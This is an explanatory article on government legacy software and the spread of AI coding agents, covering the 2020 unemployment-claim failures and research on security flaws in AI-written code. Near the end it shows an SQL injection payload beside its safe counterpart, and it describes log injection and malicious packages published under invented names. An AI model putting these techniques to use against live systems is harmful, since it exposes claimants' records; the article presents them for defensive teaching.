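# Maintaining AI-written code in long-lived critical public software

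## Decades-old public systems and the AI tools now writing code

Governments collect taxes, pay pensions and work out unemployment benefits with software, some of which has been running for more than fifty years. Programmers change it constantly because laws change and hardware wears out. Since about 2021 they have had AI tools to help write those changes, and as of late 2026, AI writes a large share of new code across the software industry. Code that AI writes for these systems may therefore stay in use for decades, through several generations of staff, suppliers and AI tools. Maintaining it means keeping it correct, secure and intelligible throughout.

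### Why public software lasts so long

A legacy system is an old system still in use that is expensive or risky to change. Benefit systems easily become legacy systems. People who live on a weekly payment cannot wait while engineers repair a program, so any replacement has to take over without missing a payday. A breakdown at the wrong moment does real harm, as happened in several American states in 2020 when claims for unemployment benefit surged. The program's rules come from statute, and legislators amend them, sometimes at a few weeks' notice and with different start dates for different groups of claimants. Officials must also be able to recalculate an old claim under the rules of its day, so lapsed rules stay in the code. After enough years nobody is sure what every part of the program does, and leaving it alone looks like the safe choice each year.

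Many of these systems run on a mainframe, a large central computer that handles huge numbers of transactions and seldom stops. Much of the work happens in batch runs, in which a program processes a whole file of records, such as every claim due for payment on Friday, usually overnight and without user input. A system's codebase, its complete set of source files, can run to millions of lines at a large agency. Many of those lines are in COBOL, a business programming language from 1959–60 that tax, benefit and banking systems still use and that the US Social Security Administration has made plans to stop using.

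Maintenance is all the work done on a system once it is in service. Programmers fix faults, such as a payment that rounds the wrong way, and update the system for new rules, such as a higher maximum weekly benefit. When a supplier retires a database or an operating system, they adapt the program to a new one. They also tidy code and replace weak parts before anything fails, which is the easiest work to put off. Putting it off is one source of technical debt, the usual name for design or coding choices that save time now but make later changes more expensive or riskier. For example, a programmer with a deadline might copy the benefit formula into a second program instead of having both programs share one. This saves time, but whoever next changes the formula has to remember to change it in both places.

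### The eleven systems on the American list

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has the most useful recent inventory of such systems. It asked the 24 major agencies for the three legacy systems they most needed to modernise, received 69, and scored them on 16 attributes, including age, supplier support, programming language, security risk and running cost. GAO's *Information Technology* (July 2025) describes the 11 highest-scoring systems but withholds their names to avoid giving attackers a list of targets.

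| Agency | Age (years) | Outdated language | Parts still supported | Modernisation plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 41 | Yes | Yes | Incomplete (finish in 2031) |
| Commerce | 30 | No | Unknown | Incomplete |
| Defense | 60 | Yes | Yes | None |
| Energy | 25 | Yes | Yes | None |
| Health and Human Services | 55 | Yes | Yes | Incomplete |
| Homeland Security | 30 | No | No | Complete (finish in September 2026) |
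| Interior | 23 | Yes | No | Complete (finish in August 2027) |
| Transportation | 31 | Yes | No | Incomplete (finish in 2030) |
| Treasury | 59 | Yes | Yes | Incomplete |
| Treasury | 51 | Yes | Yes | Incomplete |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 51 | No | No | Complete (finish in December 2028) |

Eight of the 11 systems use outdated languages, and four have hardware or software that suppliers no longer support. Seven have known security flaws that attackers could exploit. Both Treasury systems are written in COBOL and assembly language, and fewer people each year can work in either. The Environmental Protection Agency's system runs on hardware so old that engineers cannot fix the known flaws without modernising the system.

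GAO counted a plan as complete if it had milestones, a description of the work and a decision on what to do with the old system. Three systems had complete plans, six had incomplete ones and two had none. Work was reportedly under way on seven of the eight systems without complete plans. All three systems with complete plans have unsupported parts. With so few cases that may be chance, but it would make sense, because old code on working hardware doesn't force a decision the way the end of a supplier's support does. Four of the five systems over fifty years old still have supported parts, and none of those four has a complete plan.

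GAO drew up a similar list of ten systems in 2019. By February 2025 agencies had finished modernising three of them, which FedScoop reports were at the Small Business Administration, the Office of Personnel Management and the Department of Defense. Of the other seven, agencies expected to finish four within a few years and two in five years or more, and one had no completion date. Four of the seven are also on the new list.

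In the podcast *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?* (2025), Kevin Walsh, the GAO director in charge of the work, described what has happened as the systems aged. The staff who knew them have retired, and some manufacturers have gone out of business, so there are no spare parts. Eight of the 11 systems cannot adopt "zero trust", a security design that requires every user and machine to prove its identity at each step, not just when entering the network. Agencies have until 2033 to adopt it. Walsh blamed the slow pace of modernization on the size of the systems and on shortages of money and expertise. He added that an agency that doesn't plan to switch off the old system ends up maintaining two.

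Federal agencies spend more than $100 billion a year on information technology and typically report that about 80% of it goes on operating and maintaining existing systems. Replacing those systems is risky. GAO reported in *Critical Actions Needed to Urgently Address IT Acquisition and Management Challenges* (2025) that federal IT investments have too often failed over several decades. When it looked at 16 large projects, most of them to replace or modernise legacy systems, it found many at high risk of security and privacy threats, technical trouble or overspending. GAO has asked Congress to consider making modernisation plans compulsory, but as of February 2026 Congress had not legislated. An agency that plans to finish modernising in 2031 has to keep changing the old code until then, whether people or AI tools write the changes.

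### From code completion to coding agents

AI first helped programmers type faster. GitHub, the website where much of the world's software is stored and shared, introduced its assistant Copilot in July 2021. Copilot began as a code completion tool. When a programmer started a line, it proposed the rest of the line or the next several lines, which the programmer could accept or ignore. Chat tools followed, letting programmers paste in an obscure passage and ask what it did, or describe a function and get a draft back. With both kinds of tool, a person still chose the file and put each piece of code into it by hand.

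A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase, edits files, runs tests and repeats until it judges the task done. If a legislature raises the maximum weekly benefit from 1 July, a programmer using code completion finds the line that holds the maximum, and the tool helps type the new figure. A programmer using an agent describes the change in a sentence. The agent then searches for every place where the old figure occurs, edits them, runs the tests, revises the code if they fail and hands over a finished change. If the maximum also appears in a program that the tests do not cover, the agent may miss it, as a person might. But a person would have read the surrounding code during the search and might remember it next year.

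Coding agents usually deliver their work as a pull request, a proposed change that other programmers can review before it joins the main code. *Agentic Much*, a study of these agents on GitHub, dates their arrival as a distinct kind of tool to the first half of 2025, so earlier results on AI and programming concern code completion and chat.

### How much code AI writes in late 2026

No one has measured AI's share of all new code. The available figures count different things, and they are all high or rising fast.

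GitHub counted the pull requests that began as an agent's draft in its yearly review, *Octoverse* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), there were 110 million of them in September 2026, more than 40% of all pull requests that month, up from 17% in March. These figures measure how often agents start the work, and a draft may change a good deal before anyone accepts it.

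Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, which engineers then approved, up from 50% the previous autumn. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) also cites a survey by Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools, whose 1,149 respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. Cross's *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (2026) reports that a 2026 survey by JetBrains, which makes programming software, put the figure at 47%, and that 90% of respondents used coding agents every week. The two surveys' results are consistent with each other, although people are poor judges of such percentages and "significantly assisted" can cover almost anything.

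Two counts rely on traces in the code itself, since agents often sign their work as co-authors. *Agentic Much* (2026) examined 128,018 projects and estimated that between 22% and 29% had adopted coding agents by 21 February 2026. A project counts as an adopter whether agents write most of its code or very little. The website AI World (2026) looked at a million repositories of critical open-source software, the freely available components that other programs depend on, and found that agents co-authored 2% of pull requests in October 2025 and 10% in May 2026. Programmers can remove the signature, so the true figure is probably higher. It is still far below 40%, which suggests that maintainers of critical components take up agents more slowly than GitHub's users as a whole. However, the two counts use different methods, and the later one reflects four more months of growth.

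This evidence hardly covers government code. A benefit agency's COBOL may sit on the agency's own mainframe and never reach GitHub, and neither Google's engineers nor the typical survey respondent works on similar code.

### What government programmers have done with the tools

The most detailed public-sector trial took place in the United Kingdom. In July 2024 the Government Digital Service (GDS), which leads the government's digital work, chose two assistants, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini Code Assist. Civil servants used them from November 2024 to February 2025. GDS's *AI coding assistant trial* (2025) reports that 2,500 licences were available. Its blog post *Why you should use AI coding assistants in the public sector* (2025) reports that 1,900 were distributed to more than 50 organisations. The government's press release *Government coders using AI to each save 28 days a year*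 reports that 1,100 Copilot and 173 Gemini licences were redeemed, about half of those available.

GDS collected surveys and usage data. Users reported saving an average of 56 minutes per working day, which the government converted into 28 working days a year. The largest saving, 24 minutes a day, was in creating code and analysis. 65% of users said they finished tasks faster, and 58% would rather not go back to working without the tools. Only 39% thought their productivity would fall if they lost access, which is hard to reconcile with the time savings they reported.

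Programmers used just 15% of the generated code without editing it. The government took this as proof that the engineers were careful. On its own, the figure could equally mean that most of the code was not good enough to use unedited.

*Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official* (Markson, 2025) lists the weaknesses acknowledged in the trial's official report. GDS did not follow the same people from one survey to the next, so it could not easily measure change over time. Christmas fell in the middle of the trial. Time savings on different tasks may overlap, and people who like a new tool tend to overestimate how much time it saves them. The report still concluded that the assistants were valuable, which fairly reflects how users felt about them.

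The trial has a larger gap for old public systems. The measures GDS described were usage, time saved, productivity and satisfaction, none of which tracks what happened to the code after release. The trial also used tools from 2024, before agents spread. Work on legacy systems was still to come, and GDS wrote that it would look at other assistants "to test their use in remediating legacy systems".

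The British government's *AI Insights*, updated in December 2025, still reflects that earlier generation of tools and covers completion and chat. It advises developers to treat an assistant like an inexperienced colleague who has perfect recall of programming languages but little grasp of the wider business logic. They should commit only code they understand, take sole responsibility for it, keep each change small and have a human colleague review it before it joins the main branch. The guidance also encourages experiments with different models for COBOL and Natural, another mainframe language. These rules are sensible for a tool that proposes ten lines at a time, but they take much longer to follow when an agent submits a change across forty files.

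Earlier evidence agreed with the British trial. *Harnessing the Potential of Gen-AI Coding Assistants in Public Sector Software Development* (2024) found that developers using Copilot were more satisfied and that junior staff benefited most, but it warned against relying on the tool without a solid understanding of programming. It also advised agencies to consider running models on their own machines for confidential code.

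American figures are newer but more limited. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which pays benefits to former members of the armed forces, has more than 2,000 developers using AI tools and puts the average saving at over eight hours a week, MeriTalk reported. That is nearly twice the British figure, which also measures time saved. Federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in 2025, up from 1,757 the year before, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The inventory covers AI of every kind, so it does not measure how much federal code AI writes.

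The Canadian province of Alberta has gone furthest with agents. In 2025, its technology ministry set up a team to make its old systems safer and easier to maintain, using models from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Anthropic says about 50 agents scanned 466 million lines of government code in 20 hours. A rules engine first flagged known patterns, then the AI reviewed each flag and gave the exact file and line so a developer could check it. The Logic, a Canadian business publication, reported that staff also use the tools to decide which applications need upgrading and to build some of the replacements. The province has published its tools for other governments to use. It next plans to merge 185 legacy applications into 16 reusable ones, according to HTN's *Government of Alberta uses Claude AI* (2026).

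The account of the scan comes from Anthropic, which sells the models. The reported speed is still believable, because agents are good at reading code in parallel. It is too early to know how the new applications will age, since Alberta's team and everything it has built are less than two years old.

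## How unemployment systems failed when claims surged in 2020

Each American state runs its own unemployment insurance, with its own rules and software. Until March 2020, the most new claims filed nationwide in one week was 695,000, in records going back to 1967. Then the Covid-19 pandemic closed businesses, and people filed just over 6 million claims in the first week of April. *COBOLing Together UI Benefits* (Navarrete, 2026) reports that weekly claims stayed above the old record for the rest of the year. By the end of May, 33 million people had sought benefits and only 57% of them had received any, according to figures from the Century Foundation, a think tank, reported by The Markup.

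### Where claims got stuck

The Florida Auditor General's *Reemployment Assistance Claims and Benefits Information System (CONNECT)* (2021) describes how that state processes a claim, and other states follow much the same order. A claimant answers questions online, and the system checks their identity. It then uses their earnings over a fixed earlier period to decide whether they qualify and to calculate a weekly amount. That calculation is a business rule, meaning a rule of law or policy as the code carries it out. The system also notifies the former employer. If something needs checking, such as why the job ended, it raises an "issue" that the program or a staff member must settle before the claimant is paid. A nightly batch run updates the records. The claimant must then certify every week that they still qualify.

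Websites failed first. New Jersey received 7,910 new claims in the first week of March and 213,897 in a week by the end of the month. Florida had been averaging 5,690 a week, then averaged 190,351 over the next sixteen weeks, about 33 times as many. Sites crashed, and people who could not get through online phoned instead, which jammed the call centres. Some people who had filed successfully were unsure their claims had gone through and filed again, adding to the load. WHYY's *Why N.J. wants coders fluent in a 60-year-old language* reported that New Jersey's labour commissioner advised people to try early in the morning or late in the evening.

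Identity checks became a second obstacle once criminals began filing in other people's names. In *From Disrepair to Transformation*, Dixon (2020) told Congress that when a state spotted a fraud ring, it had to flag every claimant who shared the fraudsters' characteristics until each proved their identity, which could stop legitimate payments for weeks. Dixon runs the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers.

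Staff had to deal with each claim that the software could not settle. Wisconsin's system rejected more than 250,000 claims in 2020, compared with 50,000 to 100,000 in earlier years. The unit that handled them grew from 16 people to 140. Each claim also took longer because the new federal programmes had made the rules more complicated. In June the state was still working through claims from March.

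Florida's nightly run did not always update issues that staff had settled, so notices to claimants and employers went out late or not at all. This fault predated the pandemic and was not caused by claim volume. The department left it in place because the repair was large and might damage other parts of the system, including claims processing. Instead, it used scripts and reports to find the missing notices.

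Even approved claimants could get stuck at the weekly certification. To protect its old system, New Jersey assigned each person a 30-minute window to certify. The site did not work properly on phones, which 52% of users were on, so people had to find a desktop computer for their half hour. *New Jersey's Worker-centered Approach to Improving the Administration of Unemployment Insurance* (Evermore, 2023) reports that officials looked into widening the window and found that the old technology could not support it.

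### New rules to program within weeks

The CARES Act, which became law on 27 March 2020, created three benefit programmes that every state had to build into its software while claims were surging. One added $600 a week to everybody's benefit. Another gave 13 more weeks of payments to people who had used up their entitlement. The third, Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, covered people who did not normally qualify, including the self-employed and contract workers.

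The $600 was the same for everyone, so it was fairly quick to add, as Dixon told Congress. Pandemic Unemployment Assistance was much harder. A self-employed hairdresser has no employer to report her wages, so the usual earnings check doesn't work and the state needs new questions, evidence and calculations. New Jersey had the programme running in a little over a month, which was about average, and some states took nearly six weeks. New Jersey's benefits staff set up the platform without the IT department, and had to apply dozens of updates to the federal guidance while paying out $40 billion.

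The condition of the software even affected what Congress enacted. Policymakers wanted benefits to replace a larger share of former wages, but they expected that changing the benefit formula in every state's system would take too long. They settled on a flat $600 instead, according to Navarrete, who heard this from an adviser to the Speaker of the House. As a result, the median recipient got more from unemployment benefits than from their old job. Counts of late payments don't capture the harm done when hard-to-change code makes a more precise policy impractical.

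### New Jersey's appeal for COBOL programmers

In early April 2020, New Jersey's governor, Phil Murphy, asked for volunteers who knew COBOL at his daily press conference. "Literally, we have systems that are 40-plus-years-old," he said, as quoted in Communications of the ACM's *COBOL Programmers are Back In Demand. Seriously*. He predicted that one of the postmortems would be about how the state had come to need COBOL programmers, but he did not say what was wrong with the code.

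When claims surged, several states were looking for COBOL programmers at once, and there were not enough of them. Michigan Public (2020) reported that more COBOL programmers were in retirement than in IT departments. It interviewed Bill Hinshaw, the 78-year-old founder of COBOL Cowboys, a firm that keeps a list of 350 veteran programmers for emergencies.

COBOL probably was not what kept New Jersey's claimants waiting. Hinshaw, who was in touch with the state at the start of the crisis, told Communications of the ACM that the mainframe had processed every claim that reached it. The blockage was at the front end, the website that collected claims and passed them on. Ad Hoc's *The problem might not be COBOL* (2020) says New Jersey never hired any COBOL developers and blames web forms that could not handle heavy demand. Both sources have a reason to favor this explanation, since Hinshaw makes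 his living from COBOL and Ad Hoc builds government websites. Still, they agree, and their account fits the age of the site, which was a 2004 application by an outside consultant, according to NASCIO's *NJ Digital Experience Agency Program Solutions* (2025).

New Jersey restricted weekly certifications to 30-minute windows, so its mainframe may have handled everything it received without having enough capacity for full demand. Evermore, who interviewed the state's officials, calls the COBOL system fragile and poorly documented, a "black box" with code older than many of the staff. Several generations of developers had altered it, so any change could break something else. That made it harder to add the three programmes Congress had just created, even if the mainframe had spare capacity.

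New Jersey's next steps also suggest that COBOL was only part of the problem. With help from the US Digital Service, a federal team of technologists, the state rebuilt its certification pages within weeks to work on phones and use plainer wording. A later redesign cut the average time to complete an application by 48 minutes. New Jersey 101.5 (2023) reported that the system behind the pages still ran on COBOL in late 2023. The state had been trying to replace its old systems since at least 2005, with a tender that year, a contract with a large technology firm in 2008 and an attempt to share a system with New York. It had also spent eight years rewriting the program its staff use to review claims.

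### Why the backlog outlasted the surge

A short surge in claims can leave a very long queue, as simple arithmetic shows. The figures here are illustrative and do not describe any real state.

Suppose an agency can process 10,000 unemployment claims a week and normally receives 8,000, so it pays everyone on time. Then 100,000 claims arrive every week for four weeks. The backlog grows by 90,000 a week and reaches 360,000. When new claims fall back to 8,000 a week, the agency can process only 2,000 old claims a week, so clearing the backlog takes 180 weeks, or about three and a half years.

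No claimant waits that long. A claimant who files at the end of the surge has 360,000 claims ahead of them and waits 36 weeks if the agency processes claims in the order they arrive. One who files almost two years later, when the backlog is down to 160,000, still waits 16 weeks.

What matters is spare capacity, and a small increase in total capacity can multiply it.

| Claims processed each week after the surge | Spare capacity each week | Weeks to clear 360,000 claims |
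|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 180 |
| 12,000 | 4,000 | 90 |
| 20,000 | 12,000 | 30 |
| 40,000 | 32,000 | 11 |

Increasing capacity by a fifth halves the time needed to catch up. The example is milder than 2020, because real claims did not return to normal after four weeks. If claims had settled at 10,000 a week or more, this agency would never have caught up.

An unemployment system's capacity is that of its slowest step. If the website accepts 10,000 claims a week and staff can settle 15,000, improving the website helps until it accepts 15,000. Beyond that, claims wait for staff. A faster mainframe would not help in either case. Such an agency can seem to work well until a crisis, because at 8,000 claims a week it pays everyone promptly and nothing in its record shows how little spare capacity it has.

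### What the COBOL states lost

Navarrete, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, has made the most careful attempt to estimate the damage. Every state's unemployment system once ran on COBOL. He found, largely from emails to state officials, news articles and a national association's records, that 22 states had moved off it by 2020 and 28 had not. He then compared how much people in the two groups spent that year.

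The spending data cover about 10% of all American credit and debit card spending. They show the seasonally adjusted change in spending from its January level for each state and each day from 1 February to 31 December. Fifty states over 335 days give 16,750 observations.

His method is a two-way fixed-effects regression. In words, the equation is:

spending in a state on a day = state effect + day effect + β × (1 if the state uses COBOL and the date is 13 March or later, otherwise 0) + other controls + error

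The state effect accounts for anything constant about a state, such as its usual level of spending. The day effect accounts for anything that hit the whole country on a given day, such as a stimulus payment or bad news. β measures how much further spending fell in COBOL states than in the others once the emergency began on 13 March. As a hypothetical example, suppose both groups spend at their January level in February, and by June spending is down 10% in COBOL states and 7% in the others. β would then be a drop of 3 percentage points.

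The estimated gap between COBOL states and the rest was 2.8 points. It opened in early April, just after claims spiked, peaked at 4.4 points eleven weeks into the emergency, and was still 2.4 points at the end of the year. The share of claims that took more than 70 days to pay also rose 2.1 points more in COBOL states.

The comparison is fair only if spending in both groups would have moved together without the surge. Spending did move together in February and early March, but that is only six weeks. Afterwards people in COBOL states, which lean Democratic, stayed at home more, which reduces spending. Navarrete adjusts for this using each state's Republican vote in 2016. Without that adjustment the gap is 4.1 points, so this one rough measure of caution removes almost a third of it, and a better measure might remove more. Adding Covid cases and deaths does not change the estimate. Further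 controls for poverty, education, the restaurant trade and other state characteristics bring it to 2.6 points, and adding the unemployment rate brings it to 2.4.

With a standard error of 1.3 points, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from well under one point to more than five. Navarrete also assigned the COBOL label to 28 states at random 1,000 times, and compared with those results the real one was significant at the 10% level, a fairly lenient standard. He found no clear gap among the richest quarter of people, which is reassuring because few of them lost their jobs. He found none among the poorest quarter either, which is harder to explain, although the data for that group are noisier.

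Navarrete converts the 2.8 points into a loss of at least $40 billion of GDP, in 2019 dollars, from April to July 2020. That is about 0.3% of the GDP of the COBOL states. The estimate excludes spending that people seldom put on cards, such as housing, health care and cars. An earlier version of the paper, *COBOLing together UI benefits*, published by the Brookings Institution, reported the same 2.8 points but put the loss at $105 billion. The dollar figure therefore depends heavily on the assumptions behind the conversion.

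He compares this loss with the cost of modernising. Wisconsin signed a contract worth up to $16.5 million, and at that rate all 28 states could have modernised for under $500 million. That is optimistic, since Florida's replacement system cost about $81 million, and 28 systems at that price would come to $2.3 billion. The loss he estimates is still many times larger, though modernising would have avoided it only if the new systems worked.

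### Is COBOL the cause or a sign of something else?

States still using COBOL in 2020 may have had agencies with less money and fewer staff, and those shortages, rather than the language, may have delayed payments. There is good reason to suspect this, because Navarrete cites a 2013 GAO finding that lack of funds was one reason states had trouble modernising, and his regression includes no measure of agency funding or staffing.

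Money was short. Dixon told Congress that federal funding to administer unemployment insurance was $2.14 billion in 2020, down from $2.21 billion in 2001, or roughly $3.2 billion in 2020 dollars. The grants also follow the number of claims, so they shrink when unemployment is low, as it was just before the pandemic. But a national shortage affects both groups of states, and the day effects control for it. The objection holds only if the COBOL states were shorter of money than the others.

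Navarrete answers part of it. He uses COBOL from the start as a proxy for an unmodernised system, and he says he cannot attribute the whole difference to the language because COBOL states' systems may have been out of date in other ways. He also shows that these states were not generally neglectful, since they paid higher benefits on average and, before the pandemic, had a smaller share of claims more than 70 days late.

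That last fact rules out the explanation that these agencies were always slow. They may still have had no spare capacity, since an agency without it pays on time until a surge comes, as the one in the queue example did. Old code, old websites and thin staffing probably occur together, and with only 50 states, spending data can't separate their effects. The safest reading of the study is that states with old systems did worse, probably by a substantial but uncertain amount, and that COBOL's share of the effect is unknown.

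From June to December 2020, the average state paid about 19% of its claims more than 70 days late. Before the pandemic, the share was under 2.5% both in COBOL states and in the rest. The gap of 2.1 points between the two groups was small compared with that rise, so most of the delay was common to both. Evermore told New Jersey 101.5 that every state was late with its payments that year.

### Florida's newer system failed too

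Florida is the clearest case of a state whose unemployment system failed even though it had already replaced COBOL. It launched a web-based system, CONNECT, in October 2013, but in 2020 so many people could not access it that the state handed out paper forms. The forms were ten years old and did not collect all the information CONNECT required, so staff could not complete the claims. An official quoted in ABC Action News' *State report breaks down Florida's unemployment system's failings during the pandemic* said up to 50,000 applications a day were coming in at the time.

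The state's inspector general traced the failure to how the state bought the system. The 2010 contract with Deloitte, the consulting firm that built CONNECT, required capacity for at least 200,000 concurrent outside users, but testing covered only about 4,200. According to CBS News, she found that the capacity requirements "were never fully tested nor documented" and saw no evidence that the state had enforced them. Deloitte replied that 200,000 concurrent users did not mean 200,000 people on the system at the same instant. It also said that it had designed CONNECT for the caseloads of the Great Recession, at the state's direction, and that nobody could have predicted the pandemic. Its point about the pandemic is fair, but it does not explain why the test covered only about a fiftieth of the users specified in the contract. On either account, the choice of programming language did not cause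 the failure.

CONNECT had also aged quickly. At seven years old, it had the problems people usually blame on forty-year-old mainframes. Florida's auditors found 742 open defect reports in September 2020, and some of the faults dated back to 2014. One, first recorded in March 2015, let certain claimants collect an overpayment twice, and it was still open in January 2021. The department had lost staff who understood the core code. The design documents were out of date, and there was no data-flow diagram for the part of the system that calculates payments. Jonathan Satter, who was brought in to deal with the crisis, told the inspector general that some of the programming was so outdated that he could not find people to maintain it. He believed it was obsolete the day it went live.

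Florida alone doesn't refute Navarrete's average, which already counts it among the 22 non-COBOL states. Massachusetts and New Mexico strengthen the case against blaming the programming language. Dixon told Congress that both had modernised in a consortium with Florida and also had complaints and poor performance when their systems went live. She said they went back to the supplier, kept improving their systems and avoided a collapse like Florida's. She gives no figures, and she was arguing that Florida had meant its system to keep people off benefits. But her account fits the auditors' finding that the department recorded defects for years and didn't fix them.

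### What a new language or a new author would change

Moving off COBOL would have eased the shortage of people who could read the code, because a state that needs programmers quickly will find far more who know Java. As Florida found, that advantage fades if the people who understand the particular system leave and nobody keeps its documentation up to date. Replacing a system is also risky. Evermore cites an estimate by 18F, a federal technology consultancy, that only 13% of major government IT overhauls succeed.

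An AI tool that writes or rewrites code would help most with the new programmes, where programming time caused part of the delay. If a hypothetical programme brings in 20,000 claims a week, 100,000 people are waiting when it opens after five weeks of coding, compared with 40,000 after two weeks. An agent that can search for every place a rule appears would also have been useful in Wisconsin, whose system has about 8.6 million lines of code. Somebody would still have to decide what the new law means for each group of claimants and revise those decisions every time the federal guidance changes, which in New Jersey happened dozens of times.

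The next big deadline of this kind is 1 January 2027. Under a federal law of July 2025, most states must by then start checking that many adults on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, work, study or volunteer for at least 80 hours a month, unless they are exempt. States have had about eighteen months to prepare, compared with a few weeks in 2020, and can ask for more time if they fall behind. As in 2020, the software has to apply a new test, and staff have to settle the cases it can't.

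Faster programming makes checking more important, and checking was already Florida's weakest point. The auditors examined eight significant program changes that the department made for the pandemic. All eight lacked evidence of the code review that the department's own rules required, and seven lacked detailed records of the programmer's testing. Managers said that some reviews took place in undocumented meetings. An AI agent could have written the changes much faster, but the department would still have lacked evidence that they were correct.

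The remaining causes have little to do with who writes the code or in what language. CONNECT needed a realistic load test and an official willing to hold the supplier to the contract. Federal grants would still have shrunk in years when few people claimed. Wisconsin needed 124 more people to handle disputed claims. A state could let software decide those claims too, but Michigan's MiDAS system, which wrongly accused tens of thousands of claimants of fraud, shows the risk. Dixon reports that Washington, Maine and Minnesota, which her organisation credits with doing some things well in modernising, were wary of that approach and kept people closely involved.

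## How security flaws enter code written by AI

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to make software do what it should not. It often has no effect on ordinary use. A benefits website can pay every claimant correctly and on time and still let a stranger read everyone's records. An agency rushing out a new programme, as every state did in 2020, will test that claims get paid, but that test will not detect this kind of flaw.

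Security specialists sort flaws using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Each kind of flaw has a number, so researchers can check whether different AI tools make the same mistakes.

### A benefit lookup open to SQL injection

SQL is the language most programs use to query a database. Suppose a claimant types a claim number into a website to see this week's payment. Here are two ways to write the lookup in Python:

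```python
# Unsafe: joins the user's text to the command
cursor.execute("SELECT amount FROM payments WHERE claim_id = '" + claim_id + "'")

# Safe: sends the user's text separately, as data
cursor.execute("SELECT amount FROM payments WHERE claim_id = %s", (claim_id,))
```

Both versions return the right payment for an ordinary claim number. But if a visitor types `' OR '1'='1`, the unsafe version selects every row where the claim number is blank or 1 equals 1. Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns every payment in the table. The safe version searches for a claim with that exact text as its number and finds nothing.

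This flaw is SQL injection (CWE-89). Depending on what the website's database account is allowed to do, an attacker might also change or delete records. The safe version takes no more code than the unsafe one, and both give the same results when tested with real claim numbers.

### Where the flaws come from

A language model learns to write code by predicting what comes next in a large amount of existing code, much of it insecure. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Asleep at the Keyboard?* that Copilot therefore produced the most likely continuation of a file, which was not always the best one. When they asked it for C code to list the contents of a folder chosen by the program's user, all 21 usable answers let that user run other commands on the machine. The researchers suspected that the training code often contained the same mistake.

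Code already in the file also influences what the AI suggests. In one test, 11 of 22 suggestions contained a password or similar secret written directly into the program, but only 1 of 22 did when the file already loaded its database password safely from the system's settings. Existing code can also do harm. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) is about agents that copy flaws from the code around them.

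Newer models still write code with some of the same security flaws. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models from seven developers, and nearly all failed on log injection. The models' programs copied a user's text into a log without removing line breaks, so an attacker could add false entries that looked genuine. At a benefit agency, such entries could corrupt the record auditors rely on.

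Flaws also come from the request itself, because people usually describe what a program should do and leave out what it must prevent. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini for three office scripts each, such as one that emails everybody on a list. They did not mention security, and all nine scripts had flaws. The total of 45 flaws means little, though, because they told the AI tool that reviewed the scripts to list at most five problems in each. It listed five every time.

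Asking for secure code helps somewhat. *CWEval* (2025), a set of coding tasks with security tests, found that adding a security instruction raised scores by up to 9.8%. In *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025), telling models to follow good security practice considerably improved those that reason before answering but barely changed the others. Models wrote the most secure programs when the prompt listed every expected flaw, but fewer of those programs worked, and few developers could write such a list in advance.

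An agency could put its security rules in the specification, a written statement of what a program must do, separate from the code. Alenezi (2026), in *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering*, cites a 73% fall in security defects from doing this, a much larger effect than a general reminder had in the tests.

Alenezi also argues that a model works on only part of a system and cannot detect properties that depend on the whole. For example, a benefit system might let staff open only their own office's claims, with the login program enforcing the rule. An AI tool that has not read the login program might write a new report page that lets any employee open any claim. The page would look correct to anyone who read only its code. Agents can search the rest of the code, which should help if they have some indication that the rule exists.

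Finally, most programs use libraries, ready-made code that other people maintain. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026) lists invented library functions among commonly reported problems. A call to an invented function usually fails at once, so the programmer notices. An invented package name is more dangerous, because an attacker can publish a malicious package under that name and wait for someone to install it. A model may also recommend a version of a real library in which people found flaws after the model's training ended.

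Real, current libraries can also introduce security flaws. Santos de Moura and colleagues asked models to read files in YAML, a common format for settings. In Python, 80% of the working answers were insecure, mostly because they used an unsafe loading function that the task had already imported. In JavaScript, where the library's loader is safe by default, none were. An agency could therefore prevent some flaws, whichever AI tool it uses, by making the safe option the default in its shared libraries.

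### Why each way of measuring gives a different rate

Static analysis is the quickest way to look for flaws. A tool reads code without running it and compares it with known bad patterns. It can scan a whole codebase, but it misses flaws that match none of its rules and sometimes flags harmless code. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a case in which researchers checked the same Copilot programs both with CodeQL, a widely used static analysis tool, and by reading the code themselves. CodeQL found the flaw they were looking for in 18% of the programs, and the researchers found it in 74%.

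Exploit tests attack a running program. A successful attack shows that a flaw is real, but a program that passes may still be open to attacks nobody tried. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to write new attacks for the BaxBench tasks, and these broke more than twice as many programs as the existing attacks written by human experts. The researchers checked the 71 new attack tests by hand and found only one unsound, so most of the extra flaws were probably real. The new tests also missed 164 insecure programs that the experts' tests had caught, mostly because they did not look for passwords stored as plain text.

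Expert review can find flaws in a program's design as well as its code, but it is slow, and reviewers disagree. The experts who checked part of von Arx and colleagues' work often differed on whether a set of attacks was thorough enough.

Studies also differ in what they count. Suppose an AI tool writes 100 programs. Of the 80 that work, 20 have a security flaw, as do 10 of the 20 that don't work. A study could then report a flaw rate of 30% (all programs), 25% (only working programs), 50% (only programs that don't work) or 20% (programs that work but have a flaw, as a share of all 100).

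| What the study counts | Rate | Where researchers use it |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed programs, whether or not they work | 30% | Pearce and colleagues |
| Programs that work but have a flaw, out of all programs | 20% | Santos de Moura and colleagues |
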